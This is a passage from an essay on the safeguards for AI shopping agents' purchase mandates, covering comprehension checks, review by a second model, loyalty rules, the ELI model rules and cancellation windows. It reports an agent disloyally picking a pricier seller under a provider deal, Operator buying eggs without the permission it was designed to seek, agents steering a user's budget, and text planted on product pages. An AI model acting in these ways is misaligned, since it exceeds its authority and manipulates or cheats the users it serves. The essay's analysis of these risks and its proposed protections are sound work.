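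The hospital introduced teach-back after it had finished with the comparison group, so the patients weren't randomly assigned. The teach-back patients had also just practiced answering much the same questions. Randomized trials with parents and caregivers often favored teach-back too, but *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* found them too varied to combine into one estimate.

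A phone would probably use a quiz instead of a conversation, and there is less evidence that quizzes work. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomized trials of 54 ways to improve consent to medical research. Only three involved testing people and giving them feedback. In one, 100 elderly volunteers repeated a quiz up to three times if they made mistakes, and scores were 89%, compared with 69% without the repeats. The other two had 24 and 32 participants. Their scores were 10 or 11 points higher with feedback, but the difference could have been due to chance.

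In the same review, improved consent forms had a combined effect of 1.73 standard deviations, and longer discussions had an effect of 0.53. The first number is hard to trust, because only 41% of the improved forms had a statistically significant benefit and many raised scores by just a few points. Still, it is a good reason to improve the screen before adding a quiz.

An "I understand" box would be poor evidence of understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found that how well people thought they understood differed from their test results. Professionals also overestimate how often they check that people understand. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported confirming that participants understood, mostly by asking if they had questions. The same paper cites another study that recorded 82 consent discussions,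 nearly 83% of which included no confirmation of understanding.

Software would at least present comprehension questions every time. Ordinary code can check the answer to "What is the last day the agent can buy?" because the mandate contains an exact date. A correct answer, saved with the mandate, would be real evidence that the user knew about the 30 days. A question such as "What kind of shoes could it buy?" would show more about what the user understood, but grading a free answer requires a language model, and the agent that drafted the mandate would be a bad choice for this.

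The average teach-back conversation took 99 seconds. At that rate, someone who signed 50 mandates a year would spend over 80 minutes on checks, which is far too long for routine purchases like groceries. Asking one question only for mandates above $200 seems more reasonable, though regular users would soon learn to copy the date from the line above.

### A second reader

A different model, given only the user's request and the draft, could list the differences between them. The list would very likely include the missing word "waterproof". For a large purchase, a human adviser could do the same check, as a solicitor does under *Etridge*.

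Nobody seems to have tested this on shopping mandates. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's coding experiment, in which an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. But such checks miss some real cases of agents going too far, so they aren't a substitute for a careful draft.

A reviewing model is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the drafting model. Suppose one draft in 20 contains an error and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, one mandate in 100 will still be wrong. If the reviewer always misses half of the drafter's errors and catches 80% of the rest, three in 100 will be wrong. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.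 Errors were more closely correlated between models from the same provider, and the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Sellers can also create shared errors. A reviewer that reads only the request and the draft never sees text planted on a product page, but it can't verify that the cheaper boots are sold out. If it visits the same shops to find out, the same false claim can mislead both models. It should at least check stock with a different source.

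A reviewer held to California's standard for attorneys who certify gifts also shouldn't earn fees from the sellers or belong to the company that provides the drafting agent. Users would then have to pay for the review in some other way and show their requests to another company.

### Whom does the drafter work for?

A human agent owes the employer a duty of loyalty, which forbids using the position for private gain. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, but thinks they still can't be relied on to act in the user's best interests. For shoppers, the provider's interests are a more immediate problem than the agent's own.

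Desai and Riedl describe an agent told to buy a record player for less than $450. It buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300, because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase satisfies every limit, but Desai and Riedl argue that the agent, though helpful, was disloyal. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl want them to add loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest to those goals. They cite as an obstacle OpenAI's published rules from February 2025, which ranked the instructions of the company deploying a model above those of its user.

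*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents disclose conflicts of interest, and decline to answer if a conflict would harm the user enough. They currently have no such duties. Disclosure alone would probably do little, since labels and a warning barely helped readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Disclosure would be more useful to an auditor, who could run the same 1,000 requests with and without the seller's fee in the agent's instructions. If the agent's choices changed, it was not loyal. Providers would lose fees under a loyalty rule, and might charge users more.

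The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* would turn some of these ideas into law. They have no force unless a legislature adopts them. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes four of the main articles:

- Article 6 keeps the consumer in control. The supplier of the assistant must build in a step for confirming or objecting to its actions, or let the consumer opt out entirely.
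- Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest.
- Article 15 deals with the supplier's duty to warn users about trading partners it knows to be a problem.
- Article 22 limits when an assistant's action counts as the consumer's, if the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected.

Article 22 might release the user from the purchase of the canvas shoes, although the shop would reply that a user who signs a mandate for "footwear" could reasonably expect canvas. If the user won, the loss could fall on a shop that had done nothing wrong. Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented on the rules, raised this concern about fairness to traders and thought some of the liability rules might also be too heavy for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that overly rigid duties could hold back innovation. The shop would have less reason to complain if it could recover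 the loss from the assistant's supplier, which can improve the drafting.

Contracts could bring similar protections sooner. The European Law Institute is drafting standard terms for both consumer and business transactions in its project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, which is due to end in March 2027.

### Time to undo a purchase

People can judge a particular pair of shoes much more easily than a set of limits. A message on the 18th reading "Canvas trail shoes, $210, arriving on the 24th" would probably have alerted the user to all three problems. Desai and Riedl recommend that agents explain any irreversible step before taking it, and note that banks and card companies already offer purchase alerts. In a case they cite, OpenAI's Operator bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking, although it was designed to ask permission before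 significant actions. The reporter found out from a credit card notification.

A notice is only useful if the buyer can still cancel. The EU's 14-day right to cancel covers most online purchases. The US federal cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, but it doesn't cover online ones. A 24-hour cancellation period for agent purchases would be a modest addition, and an order cancelled before shipping costs the shop little.

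Under UETA's rule on electronic errors, the special right for individuals doesn't cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent, but a related provision might. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can undo an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its comments that this provision covers mistakes by machines as well as people. A user and a shop could therefore agree that the shop will check each order against a short list of required features, such as "waterproof". If the shop skipped the check, the user would have a good argument for cancelling. The shop might answer that the provision covers only errors in transmission, and that the agent's order arrived exactly as sent.

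Notices also create a risk for the user, because a company could treat silence as approval. Racioppi's design lets a person approve an action afterward, but only through a separate signed record. Shopping records should follow the same principle and log an unanswered notice as unanswered.

### The boots again

Here is the boots mandate with the best of these changes, after the agent has asked for a shoe size.

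| | Original mandate | Reworked mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Not kept | Digest of the conversation, with the text on the user's phone |
| Goods | Footwear | Six item numbers for waterproof boots in size 10 |
| Price | Up to $220 | Up to $165, or up to $185 if the user approves that pair |
| Last day to buy | 30 days after signing | The 14th, to leave time for delivery |
| Sellers | Three named shops | The same three, with a note that a fourth sells one of the pairs for $140 but the agent can't use its checkout |
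| Review before signing | None | A model from an unrelated company compares the request with the draft |
| After the purchase | Nothing | An immediate notice and 24 hours to cancel |

The canvas shoes now fail on the item number, the price and the date. The user also learns about the $140 pair and can buy it directly. Signing takes perhaps half a minute longer, mostly to enter the price and the date.

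Some problems remain. The user never mentioned having wide feet, so the boots may pinch. A seller may have listed a leaky pair as waterproof, and a reviewer that compares only the request with the draft won't detect the false listing. The agent may still choose the $165 pair over an equally good one at $150 from the same list, and few users would cancel over $15.

Manipulation before the request is harder to catch. If the agent's earlier remarks have raised the user's budget, the user may type "about $220" and enter that figure in the blank field without any prompting. The draft will match the request, so the reviewer will find no differences. Only the earlier conversation would reveal the agent's influence, and only if the phone had saved it and someone read it.

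The tighter limits can also be a disadvantage for an attentive user. If none of the six pairs is available for $185 or less by the 14th, the mandate expires and the user wears the old boots on the trip.
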